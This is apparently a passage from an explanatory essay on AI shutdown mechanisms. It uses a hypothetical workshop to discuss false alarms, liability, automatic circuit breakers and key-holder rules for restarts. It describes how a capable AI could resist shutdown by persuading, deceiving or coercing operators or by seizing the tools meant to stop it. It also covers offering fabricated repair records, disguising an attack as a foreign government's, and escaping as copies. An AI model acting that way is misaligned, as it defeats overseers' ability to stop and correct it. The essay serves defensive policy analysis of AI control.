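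The chance that a doubtful alarm is real often falls between those two figures. The workshop's most sensitive setting would produce about 53 false alarms a year. If the system tries to escape once every five years, about one alarm in 266 is real, or 0.4 per cent. Selfish operators would ignore every alarm, although society would be better off if they stopped the system each time. Clear liability rules, which O'Grady prefers to mandatory switches, would make operators pay for more of the harm, but no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

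Shutting down a system also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. O'Grady expects AI agents to become embedded in banking, power grids and water supplies, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that shutdown orders worry businesses that need to keep operating. If the workshop became the only place that could repair the local waterworks' pumps, its operators might hesitate to shut it down even after a serious alarm. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an older version of the system. For the workshop, spare pumps and a mechanic who can fit them would serve much the same purpose.

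The system can also add to the hesitation on purpose. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons the usual ways of stopping a system might fail: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the system has taken over the tools that would stop it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. They point out that a capable system could cause all four by persuading, deceiving or coercing people, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent accidents.

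In the workshop, the system might say that a sensor has failed, produce a convincing repair record and mention that a customer's pumps are due that evening. Some of this might be true. The simplest protection is a rule that the operators stop the system first and discuss the alarm afterwards, using evidence the system didn't supply. The system can't argue while it is off, although it could have prepared its case in advance.

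### When nobody knows who is attacking

Governments also have reason to hesitate when they don't know who is behind an attack. Across four runs of RAND's cyberattack exercise, participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

If an AI system attacked on its own, retaliating against China would do nothing to stop it and might start a war. Shutting down American AI agents would be a sensible response to a rogue system, but during a Chinese attack it could remove tools that the defenders needed. A rogue system would benefit from making its attack look like a foreign government's, because officials might spend the first hours investigating the wrong suspect.

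Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because the agents had already spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. The four role-playing sessions suggest that disagreement about the culprit can delay a decision even when everyone accepts that an attack is under way, though they can't show how often real officials would choose badly.

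The workshop's operators have an easier decision, because if their sensors detect a break-in, they can stop their own system without knowing who caused it. If an outside attack then ends, that is some evidence that their system was behind it. If the attack continues, someone else may be responsible, or a copy that has already escaped.

### Leaving the decision to a machine

Revenue concerns and excuses don't affect an automatic trigger. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September about its plan to automate shutdown in severe cases.

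Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, goes much further and proposes keeping the switch out of the hands of both government and industry. Simple mechanical breakers with no internet connection would trip in an emergency and cut power to the internet, and with it to AI. An AI system couldn't hack such a breaker remotely, but the breaker would need a reliable way to detect an emergency. A false alarm that shuts down the internet would also do far more damage than one that stops a workshop.

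Automatic triggers therefore work best where the signal is clear and a mistaken stop does little harm. Three missed replies from the workshop's enclosure meet both conditions, but a suspicious passage in a million lines of logs doesn't. A person would still have to judge the passage, perhaps with the system slowed down in the meantime.

Someone also has to be able to adjust the trigger and restart the system after a stop. If one engineer can do both alone, that engineer effectively holds the switch, and the system needs to persuade only one person. The workshop's operators could let any one of the five key-holders stop the system but require four to restart it or to make the sensors less sensitive. One dishonest or overcautious holder could then keep the workshop closed until the others replaced that person.
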